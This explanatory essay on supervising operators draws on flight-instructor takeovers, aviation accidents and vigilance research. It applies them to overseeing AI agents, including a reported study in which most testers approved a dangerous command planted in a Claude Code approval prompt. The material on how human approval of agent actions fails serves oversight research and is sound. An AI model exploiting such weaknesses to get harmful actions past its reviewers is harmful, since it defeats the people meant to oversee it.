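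Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Instructor, Student Pilot Both at Fault in $10 Million Helicopter Crash* explains that the instructor used the cyclic, the stick that tilts the rotor, but never lowered the collective, the lever that controls lift. Lowering the collective is the recommended way to prevent this kind of rollover. The helicopter was leaning right under the student's control, so moving the stick left was the obvious response, and the accident took only a few seconds. The instructor warned the student that he was doing something wrong by saying "no, no, no", but he didn't tell him to lower the collective.

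The instructor in a T-38C jet trainer made a sound correction too late. His student undershot the final turn and let the speed fall, according to Air Force Times' *Pilots’ errors upon descent led to fatal T-38 crash in February*. The instructor levelled the wings, raised the nose and selected maximum afterburner, but the jet had already slowed to 155 knots and was falling at 1,100 feet a minute. It hit power lines and trees short of the runway, and both men died. *Pilot Error, Instructor Delay Caused Deadly T-38 Crash at Vance, Report Finds* (2020) describes a November 2019 crash in which the instructor did not take over at all. The student began a braking manoeuvre too soon after touchdown, and the T-38 hit another aircraft and rolled over. The student and instructor both died.

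A supervisor who takes over has to deal with whatever the operator has already done to the controls. In *Defensive Posturing*, an article on flight instruction, Lewis describes an instructor in a T-44, a twin-propeller trainer, who missed the V1 call during takeoff. V1 is the speed beyond which it is too late to stop safely on the runway. Several knots past V1, the student decided to stop and put the propellers into reverse. With the end of the runway approaching, the instructor took control and tried to take off, but the throttles jammed on the reverse side of idle when he pushed them forward. The aircraft rose a few feet and crashed beyond the runway, though both pilots survived. Either stopping or continuing the takeoff might have turned out better than switching from one to the other.

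### The three-step exchange

When an aircraft has two sets of controls, both people can end up flying at once, or each can think the other is flying. The FAA blames many accidents on such misunderstandings, particularly between students and instructors. It recommends using the same spoken exchange every time control changes hands.

An instructor handing over control says, "You have the flight controls." The student takes them and replies, "I have the flight controls." The instructor then repeats the first phrase so that the student knows the instructor heard the reply. Ideally, someone also looks to check that the right person's hands are on the controls. When control goes back to the instructor, the student keeps flying until the instructor has said, "I have the flight controls," so that someone is always flying the aircraft.

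The spoken exchange of controls works well when nothing is wrong, but its three short phrases might take four seconds, and an aircraft descending at 1,200 feet a minute would lose 80 feet in that time. The FAA therefore tells instructors to take the controls in an emergency and calmly announce it, without waiting for an answer. The routine exchange is partly practice for this. The FAA expects students who use it habitually to give up the controls more willingly and promptly when an instructor needs them.

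Lewis adds that pilots should use the word "controls", because "I got it" might mean that the speaker can see another aircraft. For pilots who sit one behind the other and talk over an intercom, he suggests agreeing on a signal, such as shaking the stick, in case the intercom fails.

Even a clear handover can be incomplete. *Who's in control?* (2015), from Australia's transport safety investigators, the ATSB, describes a crosswind landing at Leongatha in May 2015. A gust pushed a small Victa Airtourer off the centreline and it bounced hard. The student applied full power for a go-around, but the aircraft kept drifting and did not climb. The instructor called "taking over", the student let go, and the instructor lowered the nose to gain speed.

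The student then saw that the flaps were down and raised them without asking, thinking that it would help. Flaps give a wing extra lift at low speed, so raising them near the ground can make an aircraft sink. The aircraft descended, hit the airport fence and flipped over it. Both people escaped with minor injuries. The instructor had taken the stick, but the student evidently did not think that "taking over" included the flap lever.

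### When the other person keeps hold

Sometimes the student doesn't let go of the controls. In October 2010, an instructor and student took off from Rising Fawn, Georgia, in a weight-shift aircraft that drifted towards a windsock. AOPA's *‘Dual’ control* recounts that the instructor said he was taking control and tried to correct the path, but the student stayed frozen on the controls. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and hit the ground. The student later said he had not known the instructor was trying to take over.

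Spoken instructions may fail when a student is most frightened, and so may physical force. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 229758* (2019) describes a pilot who froze during a practice stall over the Florida Everglades. He did not respond to orders to let go of the controls, and the instructor could not overpower him. Radar showed the aircraft between 100 and 500 feet about a minute and a half before its altitude data ended, so the instructor probably had little time to struggle for control.

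The other pilot's leverage or interference, as well as strength, can hinder an instructor who tries to take control. In a weight-shift accident in Maryland, the instructor said that the pilot in the rear seat had more leverage on the controls than he did. In another Maryland accident, the instructor tried to hold up the nose of a Piper to soften a landing while the other pilot pushed against him. That pilot held a commercial licence and was training to be an instructor, so the problem isn't limited to panicking beginners. Pilots may also interfere after they think they have let go. AOPA advises them to take their feet off the pedals as well, and cites a 2016 accident at Durango, Colorado, in which the other pilot's interference stopped the instructor from keeping the aircraft straight.

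The FAA warns that anxious students can be "incredibly strong" and tells instructors not to let them stay on the controls during a recovery. This is sound advice, but instructors can't always enforce it, because dual controls connect both people to the same linkage without giving the instructor priority. An instructor judging how long to wait should therefore allow for the chance that taking control will require several seconds or fail.

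Instructors can also fail to let go of the controls. In AOPA's *You have the flight controls*, an examiner recalls testing a would-be instructor whose hands and feet kept creeping back to the controls until she could feel him flying. The test went badly for him. A student who feels unexplained pressure on the stick can't tell which movements are her own, and may reasonably wonder whether the instructor has already taken over.

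### Two hundred reports from training flights

The accidents above are individual cases, and editors may have picked them because they made good lessons. In *Communications-Related Incidents in General Aviation Dual Flight Training*, Etem and Patten studied a larger set from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report incidents. From 582 candidates for 1988 to 1996, they selected 200 reports in which something said between an instructor and a trainee had contributed to an incident. Instructors wrote 84 percent of these and trainees the rest.

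Confusing, wrong or misleading statements were the most common problem on the instructor's side, at 30 percent of citations, followed by delayed or withheld comments, at 16 percent. One report could produce several citations, so these aren't percentages of flights. Whatever the instructor had done, the trainee usually responded late or inappropriately. Some trainees didn't challenge instructions they believed were wrong, much as the student in Florida said he had given way.

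One trainee reported that the instructor had offered him control "if you, uh, want it". The trainee probably said "OK" instead of the usual reply. He began to raise the nose for landing, thought he felt the instructor push forward, and relaxed. The nosewheel hit first and the aircraft bounced, but it was undamaged.

Etem and Patten recommend instructions that name the action to take. If a trainee is about to enter controlled airspace without clearance, "turn left 90 degrees" works better than "where are you going?" Neither "It's low" on flight 214 nor "no, no, no" in the helicopter names an action. A trainee who hears either has to work out what is wrong and then what to do, which leaves less time to recover.

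The delayed comments are harder to judge. Etem and Patten point out that instructors commonly deliberately let trainees make mistakes, so a delay may have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly. The study also cannot show how often poor communication causes trouble in training, because the researchers chose only reports in which it had. Most of the incidents were less serious than the accidents above. About half of the consequences cited were failures to follow an air traffic clearance, and only 13 percent involved damage to the aircraft. The study is better evidence of how instructors and trainees misunderstand each other than of how often those misunderstandings lead to crashes.

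### Saving time before anything goes wrong

The simplest precaution is for instructors to stay close to the controls. Lewis tells them to keep their hands and feet ready to take over but not resting on the controls, because that can make the aircraft wobble and undermine the student's confidence. If the driving instructor had held his foot just above the brake and needed 0.2 seconds instead of 0.7, he would have started braking nearly seven metres sooner at 30 miles an hour. Lewis also suggests telling students beforehand when to expect the instructor's hands to come close, so that they don't think the instructor is alarmed.

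Altitude gives an instructor much more time to recover than quick reactions do. Lewis was once teaching stalls at 8,500 feet when a student let one go too far and the aircraft rolled almost upside down. The same delay at 500 feet would probably have killed them both, but at that height Lewis had time to take control, complete the roll and explain what had gone wrong. The student then did several good recoveries.

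An instructor can estimate the height needed for an exercise in advance. If the aircraft sinks at *v* feet per second, the instructor takes *t* seconds to notice, decide and take control, and the correction itself uses up *r* feet, an error must begin at a height of at least

*h* = *vt* + *r*.

Suppose the aircraft is sinking at 1,000 feet a minute, or about 17 feet per second. If the instructor needs six seconds to begin the recovery, and the recovery uses 150 feet, the minimum height is about 250 feet. If the student holds on to the controls for another three seconds, the minimum rises to about 300 feet. A sensible instructor would add a good deal more, because at the minimum height the aircraft would just touch the ground as the recovery ended.

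AOPA recommends setting strict altitude limits and agreeing on who is pilot in command before the flight. The instructor then no longer has to judge whether a particular descent can continue, which removes most of the time spent deciding. The student also knows what to expect, which matters because, as Lewis points out, students often don't know how far an instructor wants a manoeuvre to go. Lewis would also let students call a "Training Time Out" if they have serious doubts, after which the instructor must act at once. If the two pilots in Florida had agreed that either would climb away at 300 feet, they would have had no reason to argue at 200, though a limit of 50 feet, the height the examiner apparently wanted, would not have helped.

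Pilots sometimes break limits that were agreed in advance. GA Crash Analysis' *Loss of Control in Flight · NTSB ERA21FA258* records an accident at Yulee, Florida, in June 2021 that killed two people. The instructor was teaching slow flight below the school's minimum recovery altitude, and then reacted late to a stall. The Asiana crew also flew through their airline's 500-foot limit without making the usual callout. Another of the airline's limits did have some effect on the same approach. The relief first officer knew that the descent rate should not exceed 1,000 feet a minute below 1,000 feet. He called out "sink rate" three times, and the pilots reduced the descent rate, though they were slow to respond. He had a single number to watch and wasn't flying, whereas the two pilots had to check several conditions at 500 feet while busy with other tasks.

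An alarm can do some of a supervisor's monitoring if it sounds early enough. Flight 214's low-speed warning was designed to prevent stalls in cruise, when an aircraft has plenty of height to recover. The NTSB suggested that a warning for the landing approach may need to account for speed, height and how quickly the engines respond. Such an alarm would sound when the margin for recovery was running out, rather than at a set speed that might be harmless at 30,000 feet but leave too little time to recover at 100 feet.

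Unlike flight instructors, driving instructors have a control that only stops the vehicle, the second brake pedal. The learner can keep steering while the instructor brakes, so they don't have to agree on who is driving, and the instructor has little chance of choosing the wrong correction in a hurry. The helicopter on the slope had a similar control, the collective. Lowering it would have reduced the lift that was helping to roll the helicopter over, whichever way the student was holding the stick.

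A stopping control is useful only while stopping is possible. The T-44 student tried to stop when too little runway was left. An aircraft in the air can't stop, and a go-around needs height, speed and engine power that the crew may already have lost. A stop button for an AI agent is also useless if the agent finishes a harmful action before anyone can press it.

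## How attention fades while nothing goes wrong

The instructor on Asiana flight 214 was slow to notice the falling speed on an approach where much was already going wrong. Supervisors more often spend hours watching somebody do everything right. During the Second World War, psychologists began studying how long periods of uneventful watching affect attention, because British aircrew were missing submarines.

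### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, Royal Air Force crews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German U-boats. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory version of the job that Mackworth built. A line like a clock hand moved round a white background in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Observers watched it for two hours and reported each double jump. In Mackworth's 1948 results, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Later researchers found the same decline, called the vigilance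 decrement, in many other tasks. Typically, at least half of the total loss occurred in the first 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) also found that feedback made the decline shallower. Most supervisors get little feedback of this kind, because nobody tells an instructor about an error that he missed and the student happened to correct.

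### Failing to see and failing to report

An observer can miss double jumps for two reasons. He may have become worse at telling them from single jumps, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or he may see as well as before but want more evidence before he reports one, which they call a stricter criterion. The criterion works much like a supervisor's threshold for intervening.

Researchers separate the two by counting false alarms as well as hits. If *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then

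sensitivity *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

criterion *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

Suppose an observer starts by reporting 84 percent of the signals and 16 percent of the non-signals. His *d′* is 2 and his *c* is 0. An hour later he reports 69 percent of the signals and 7 percent of the non-signals. He is missing almost twice as many signals, but his *d′* is still about 2, and only his *c* has changed, to about 0.5. If he had reported 31 percent of the non-signals instead of 7 percent, his *d′* would have halved and his *c* would have stayed at 0.

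Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether observers usually adopt a stricter criterion or lose sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate recount that most studies up to the late 1970s pointed to a stricter criterion, but a 1995 analysis of 42 later studies found that sensitivity fell in most conditions. Critics replied that much of this fall could be an illusion. In an easy task, observers make almost no false alarms to begin with. If they become stricter, their hits fall but their false alarms can hardly fall further, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity even though sensitivity hasn't changed.

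McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tried to get round this by varying the strength of the signal and comparing how 99 young adults responded early and late in the task. Late in the task, participants used a stricter criterion, were less sensitive to the signal and had more lapses, which are moments when a person's answer no longer depends on what is on the screen. In a larger experiment, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, asked 356 people to judge the distance between two small marks, 40 times a minute, against flickering visual noise, conditions chosen to make a loss of sensitivity likely. They again found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but they found strong evidence against any loss of sensitivity. They traced an earlier study's apparent loss to a badly specified statistical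 model.

If this holds for supervisors, an instructor late in the afternoon can still recognise a bad approach when he pays attention, but he is more likely to be thinking about something else or to need more convincing that an approach is bad.

### Tired, bored or no longer expecting anything

Psychologists have several explanations for the decline, which lead to different predictions. On the depletion account, watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the brain can restore it. Harder tasks should then cause steeper declines, and several experiments have found this, particularly after people have lost sleep. But Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, point out that the decline begins very soon and that brief breaks or a change in the task can quickly reverse it. Such a quick recovery is hard to explain if the supply has run out.

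According to the mind-wandering account, attention fades because people doing a monotonous task start thinking about something else. Performance should therefore be worst on dull tasks and improve when tasks are more interesting. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks to do, and another in which people reported more off-task thoughts as time went on. The account doesn't easily explain why performance also declines on complex tasks that people cannot do mindlessly. A compromise is that both too much and too little demand are harmful. One experiment found a decline at low and high mental load but none in between, though researchers have not always been able to repeat that result.

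According to the expectation account, observers at first overestimate how often signals will occur. Suppose somebody expects a signal every minute but gets one every five minutes. At first he reports doubtful events as signals, so he catches most of the faint real ones. As he learns the true rate, he needs stronger evidence before he reports a signal. Hits and false alarms should therefore fall together, while his ability to tell signals from other events stays the same. A 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this account, finding that observers tended to report too many signals at first and then moved towards the true rate. People who train with frequent signals also continue to detect more of them after the signals become rare, which fits the idea that training taught them to expect signals.

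McCarley and colleagues' large experiment counts against depletion, because if depletion were the cause, a demanding task should have worn down people's ability to tell signals from noise. The results fit a mixture of lower expectations and mind-wandering. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe two further studies in which increasing people's motivation and interest reduced the decline. These studies also seem to count against depletion, since wanting to do well shouldn't replace something the brain has run out of. Defenders of depletion could answer that the brain holds back a reserve of fuel and uses it only when a task seems worth the effort. Nobody has yet shown that such a reserve causes or prevents the vigilance decrement.

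Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory fully explains why attention fades, which seems right. The cause still matters to anyone organising supervision. A rest should help a supervisor who is tired, and a more varied job should help one who is bored. Neither will do much for a supervisor who has correctly learned that the operator hardly ever makes a mistake, because neither changes how often the operator makes mistakes.

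### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a task. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and it is particularly bad for supervisors because the errors they most need to catch are usually the rarest.

A game about airport security shows how large the effect can be. Players searched luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. They found 27 percent of these very rare items and 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of this difference may come from unfamiliarity, since players may not recognise an item they have hardly ever seen.

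Professionals are also susceptible. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn and cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards when hazards were rare. In some experiments, the misses came from answering too fast rather than failing to see, and people caught their own mistakes when they had a chance to correct their previous answer.

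The learner who forgot to brake did so on one approach in 1,000, which is rarer than the 0.15 percent in the game. We assumed that her instructor caught 99 percent of these failures. If he did only as well as the players, he would miss about seven in ten. A real instructor should do much better than the players, because he is in the car and its failure to slow down is easier to notice than a small object in a crowded bag, but 99 percent was still a generous assumption.

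The overall frequency of errors can also mislead supervisors. Someone who reads mammograms may see cancer in up to 1 percent of them, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Similarly, an instructor may correct a student twenty times in an hour and still be unprepared for a student who freezes on the controls, because none of the twenty errors resembled that.

### Sixteen airline pilots

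Most of this evidence comes from people watching screens in laboratories. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) instead studied airline pilots doing a monitoring task from their own job. Since the 1970s, one pilot on an airliner has flown while the other, the monitoring pilot, watches for problems. The monitoring pilot must call out certain altitudes as the aircraft climbs or descends.

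The researchers put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a full-motion simulator. Each acted as monitoring pilot for two arrivals and one approach, about 16 minutes each, and had nine altitudes to call out. A second pilot, working for the researchers, sat in the other seat and did as asked but volunteered no help. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the monitoring pilot was thinking about the flight or something else.

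The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one of the 16 made all nine. They did not get significantly worse from the first callout of a flight to the third. But they made 82 percent of their callouts when they were only monitoring, and just 42 percent when they were talking or operating equipment as the callout came due.

When the pilots had nothing to do except monitor, they reported thinking about other things 43 percent of the time, and they were at least as likely to do so at the start of a flight as at the end. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how rarely a flight needs their attention, so they can start daydreaming immediately.

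Pilots who daydreamed missed callouts more often than focused pilots on arrivals, but less often on approaches. On an arrival, one altitude follows another without a break. Pilots who reported off-task thoughts shortly after a callout was due had made 68 percent of those callouts, compared with 91 percent for pilots who were thinking about the flight. An approach has gaps between altitudes, and pilots fitted 32 of their 38 off-task thoughts into these gaps. On approaches, the daydreamers made 92 percent of their callouts, compared with 70 percent for the others.

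The same pilots also flew two arrivals themselves, one of them with the highest level of automation. During that arrival, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring had much the same work, watching the automation. Even so, pilots reported off-task thoughts 41 percent of the time when monitoring and 21 percent when flying. Feeling responsible for a task seems to keep people's minds on it, so those who only watch someone else work may find it harder to pay attention.

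Casner and Schooler's study was observational, so it cannot prove that interruptions or daydreams caused the misses. Neither explained 12 of the 35 misses. Each flight had only three callouts, so the researchers could also have overlooked a modest decline. But the callouts were routine and the pilots knew exactly what to look for, so an unexpected error by the other pilot would probably have been harder to catch.

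### Outside the laboratory

These pilots showed no decline, which supports an old complaint about vigilance research. Robert Mackie argued in 1987 that people at work can seldom just sit and watch, because other duties keep interrupting them. Peter Hancock has gone further, arguing that experimenters create the decline by giving a dull monitoring task to people who have no reason to care about it.

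Performance has held up in some real and realistic tasks. One study of people reading mammograms found no fall in their ability to detect signs of cancer. In experiments from the 1960s, observers watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. Supervising an AI agent also depends more on understanding text than on spotting a faint blip. Vigilance experiments that test understanding are less common, but *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* describes a task that relied more on judgement than eyesight. The study found more lapses over time, but only modest effects on how people responded.

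Hemmerich and colleagues reply that declines do occur outside the laboratory. They cite studies of automated driving in which drivers got worse at detecting critical events over time, as well as studies of surveillance and military monitoring. Sharpe and Tyndall report that trained lifeguards became markedly worse at detecting drowning within ten minutes, whatever their experience. Mackworth's research also began with a failure on the job, by crews who had very strong reasons to do it well.

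The objection therefore shows that not everyone's attention follows Mackworth's curve, but it doesn't refute the idea that attention fades at work. The decline seems most likely when the supervisor has little to do except watch. A driving instructor talking to a learner is much like Casner and Schooler's pilots, with plenty of interruptions and no long watch. A safety driver alone in a car that drives well is closer to the radar operators. Both kinds of supervisor may miss a lot. For the pilots, a constant miss rate of 25 percent was a much bigger problem than any change over 16 minutes.

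### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a much larger study of people supervising an agent. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, and it can show the user an approval prompt before each command. The same publication announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts for many customers.

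A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

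Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, from which the remaining numbers follow:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the dangerous commands it blocked. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the testers and the check probably found some of the same commands hard to recognise as dangerous. Adding the testers' decisions to the check's would have raised the proportion of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

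In Anthropic's test, testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The drop could reflect a vigilance decrement, which is a decline in attention over time. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at a random point, and if it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest from the start.

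Even if time caused the whole difference, it would explain only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as testers did early in a session, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved more than 870. Most of the problem was there from the start, as it was for the airline pilots.

The testers also differ from a radar operator who looks away at the wrong moment, because everyone who approved the dangerous command answered a prompt that was in front of them. They may not have read it, or may have read it and assumed it was harmless like the others. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, so we cannot calculate their sensitivity and criterion. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's prompts in ordinary work, and that experience would lead almost anyone to expect the next one to be fine. Complacency may also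 have contributed.

The study is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands at a very high rate, but the rate could be quite different for people at work. The testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code, because it wasn't theirs, so they may have been more careless than people protecting their own files. But a developer who has approved thousands of prompts over several months may read them less carefully than a tester in a single session. The figures also call for caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and was using the results to justify a change to it.

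### Breaks, second tasks and second people

A British driving examiner's job should make it fairly easy to stay attentive. A test lasts 38 to 40 minutes, and the examiner has plenty to do besides watch. *Car driving test* has examiners give directions, set manoeuvres and record faults on a tablet under more than thirty headings, from harsh use of the clutch to hesitating when it is safe to go. Afterwards the examiner explains the result and meets the next candidate.

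Marking may keep examiners alert, though no study of examiners described here tests this. It gives them a reason to look for small faults, and an examiner who is looking for a missed mirror check will probably be watching when the candidate pulls out in front of a van. Events that need a response are also fairly frequent, since examiners physically intervene in about one test in eight. But Casner and Schooler's pilots missed more than half of their callouts when they were busy with another task, and an examiner looking down at a tablet can't see the road. Marking may help most when the examiner does it after the danger has passed, as DVSA's advice to wait until an event is over suggests.

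Safety drivers have a harder job because they may watch a car drive correctly for hours, with no faults to mark. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its lone safety driver was looking away from the road. Employers can limit shift lengths, put two people in the car or use a camera to check where the driver is looking. Research on vigilance gives some idea of how well each measure might work.

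Shorter shifts should reduce sleepiness, but they may do little about the vigilance decrement. If a driver's attention falls in the first half-hour, cutting an eight-hour shift to four still leaves three and a half hours at the lower level. Frequent breaks look more promising, because a half-hour away from the clock could restore the performance of Mackworth's observers. Two drivers could take turns at the wheel, though the one off duty would need to rest properly instead of keeping watch too.

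When two people are watching, the benefit of the second depends on how often they both miss the same errors. Two people who each miss 25 percent of errors would together miss about 6 percent if their misses were unrelated. In practice, each may relax because the other is there, or the same conversation may distract them both. On flight 214, three pilots were watching the approach and none noticed that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed.

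A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, and a warning could then bring the driver's eyes back to the road. But the camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. Response times may reveal more, since Lupiáñez and colleagues describe research in which patterns in response times predicted imminent lapses. A safety driver makes few responses to measure while the car drives without trouble, but someone overseeing an AI agent makes one at every approval prompt, and a person who approves a long command in half a second has almost certainly not read it.

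## Why good performers are watched less closely

A supervisor who is neither tired nor bored may still watch less closely because the person in the other seat is skilled. Some relaxation is reasonable, but American accident records raise the possibility that instructors relax too much with licensed pilots.

Kenny counted 436 airplane accidents between 2002 and 2011 with an instructor on board teaching a beginner, 47 of them fatal. Another 615 accidents, 115 of them fatal, happened during lessons for pilots who already held a licence. These lessons ranged from training for new qualifications to the periodic reviews that American pilots need to keep flying.

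Without reliable figures for hours, comparing the accident rates means guessing how instructors' time was split between beginners and licensed pilots. Beginners had 47 fatal accidents and licensed pilots had 115. If beginners got two-thirds of the teaching time, the licensed pilots' fatal accident rate would be about five times higher than theirs. If beginners got 80 percent, it would be nearly ten times higher. The two rates would be equal only if licensed pilots took up 71 percent of instructors' hours, which seems unlikely if AOPA is right that beginners do most of the flying in training.

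Misplaced trust would explain this pattern. An instructor who expects a licensed pilot to cope stays further from the controls, notices problems later and gives the pilot longer to fix them. But lessons for licensed pilots differ from beginners' lessons in several other ways that could make them more dangerous.

### Collisions, aircraft and engines

Mid-air collisions explain almost none of the difference. Flights with licensed pilots had nine, all fatal, and beginners' flights with an instructor had five, three of them fatal. Excluding these collisions, the licensed pilots' fatal rate would still be 4.8 times higher on the two-thirds assumption.

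The type of aircraft matters much more. Beginners nearly always learn in simple airplanes with one engine and fixed landing gear. These made up 94 percent of the aircraft in beginners' accidents with an instructor. The figure for licensed pilots was 54 percent, because many were flying airplanes with two engines or retractable landing gear, which tend to be faster and heavier.

In Kenny's breakdown by aircraft, the most ordinary kind of trainer has fixed landing gear and a nosewheel. Beginners had 355 accidents in these aircraft, 37 of them fatal, and licensed pilots had 183, 41 of them fatal. If beginners flew two-thirds of the training hours in these aircraft too, the two groups would have about the same accident rate, but the fatal accident rate would be 2.2 times higher for licensed pilots. The true ratio is probably larger, because licensed pilots do some of their training in other aircraft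 and so spend fewer hours in these than this assumes.

Engine failures offer a rough check on the assumption about hours, because they don't depend on how much the instructor trusts the pilot. Lost engine power caused 67 accidents with beginners and about 78 with licensed pilots. If engines failed equally often per hour in both groups, and failures led to accidents equally often, licensed pilots had about 54 percent of the teaching time. Their fatal rate across all aircraft would then be about twice the beginners' rate instead of five times. The estimate is crude because complicated aircraft have more parts that can fail, which would make the figure for licensed pilots' hours too high.

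### Harder lessons

It is much harder to adjust for what licensed pilots were practising. Instrument training had the deadliest accidents, with 21 of 51 fatal, but poor instrument flying caused only three of those 21. Training in twin-engine aircraft had 65 accidents, 13 of them fatal, and most of the 65 happened during real or simulated engine failures.

Pilots getting used to an unfamiliar type of aircraft had the most accidents, 81, of which 18 were fatal. More than a third of the 81 were in antique or experimental aircraft, which the instructor might not have known well either. Kenny tells instructors to be realistic about their own ability in such aircraft. He also wants a pilot the instructor doesn't know to demonstrate competence before the instructor relies on it, even if the pilot owns the aircraft.

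Good pilots may also prevent more minor accidents themselves. About 19 percent of the accidents with licensed pilots were fatal, compared with 11 percent of those with beginners and an instructor. Kenny found a similar difference between beginners' flights with an instructor and their solo flights, where only 3 percent of accidents were fatal. He thinks instructors prevent many small mishaps, so a larger share of the remaining accidents are serious. A licensed pilot who corrects his own bounced landings could raise the fatal share in the same way, even if the instructor pays just as much attention.

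Trust could still account for some of the difference, but accident counts can't show how much, because they don't record when each instructor noticed the problem.

A later review by the AOPA Air Safety Institute and Liberty University counted 287 fatal training accidents from 2000 to 2019. The rate fell from 0.49 per 100,000 hours in the first five years to 0.26 in the last five. The review doesn't separate beginners from licensed pilots, so the gap between them may have narrowed or widened.

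According to AOPA's *Fatal Flight Training Accident Report 2000 - 2019*, the number of training flights in fatal mid-air collisions fell from 21 in the first decade to 6 in the second, with about the same number of hours flown. Fatal losses of control during takeoff, climb or a go-around rose slightly, from 23 to 25. If an instructor reacts a second late because they trust the student, the delay matters most at these stages, when the aircraft is close to the ground.

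### A pilot with 1,500 hours

On 30 August 2023, a US Air Force UH-1N Huey helicopter crashed beside a runway at Cheyenne, Wyoming. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Instructor's 'Overconfidence' Blamed for 2023 Wyoming UH-1 Crash*, the pilot had 1,500 flying hours, almost all in Hueys, and the civilian instructor had 4,000. The pilot had not flown for three months for medical reasons, and the flight was meant to bring his emergency training up to date. The instructor completed a risk worksheet before takeoff, and the crew's score put the flight in the "Low" category, according to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2024).

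They were practising a landing without engine power, in which the engine idles and air rushing up through the rotor during the descent keeps the blades turning. In the version they chose, the pilot also turns 180 degrees on the way down. He banked too steeply and let the nose drop too far. The helicopter should have descended at no more than 3,000 feet a minute, but it averaged 4,185 and at one point reached 5,200.

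The instructor told the pilot to watch the helicopter's nose. The pilot later told investigators that he had raised it, but the flight recorder showed that he hadn't. At about 200 feet, the instructor called for a go-around. The engine was still idling, and at the average rate of descent they were less than three seconds from the ground. The helicopter hit the ground tail first, 20 seconds after the manoeuvre began, and ended up upside down. All three people on board escaped with minor injuries.

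Air Force guidance makes the instructor responsible for correcting a simulated emergency at the first sign that the aircraft's performance is deteriorating. Investigators concluded that the instructor in this case had instead "relied on an overconfident assessment" of the pilot's ability to fix the problem. Trust was only part of their explanation, because they also thought he had fixated on particular cues and had too much to do. They blamed the pilot for causing the rapid descent and the whole crew for carrying out the recovery incorrectly.

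The instructor had some reason to be confident, because 1,500 hours in one type is good evidence of skill. But that evidence was three months old, and the reason for the flight was that the pilot was out of practice. Recent performance on the same manoeuvre would have been a better guide than total hours.

### The last lesson before the test

Complacency is a weaker explanation for an accident at Northeast Philadelphia Airport on 22 May 2008. An instructor and student were practising landings in a Grumman AA-1C, touching down and taking off again without stopping. This was meant to be the student's last lesson before his private pilot test. He had flown 87 hours, all in that model, and the instructor had flown 800 hours in it.

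The two men had been turning left after each takeoff. As they climbed after their last takeoff, the controller told them to turn right instead. Neither replied, but the aircraft banked right at about 200 feet, much lower than pilots normally turn. The bank steepened, the wing stalled, and the aircraft hit a parked trailer and caught fire, killing both men.

A wing stalls at a higher speed in a banked turn because it has to produce extra lift to hold the aircraft up. According to the Grumman's handbook, the aircraft stalled at about 65 miles an hour in a 20-degree bank and 90 in a 60-degree bank. Its normal climbing speed was 95, so the pilots had almost no speed to spare in a steep turn just after takeoff.

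In a column for AOPA, Kenny suggests that the unexpected instruction may have startled the student into turning too early and pulling back too hard. With a student this close to his test, the instructor would have expected to do little more than offer advice, so he wasn't ready to grab the controls. Kenny warns instructors not to let confidence turn into complacency.

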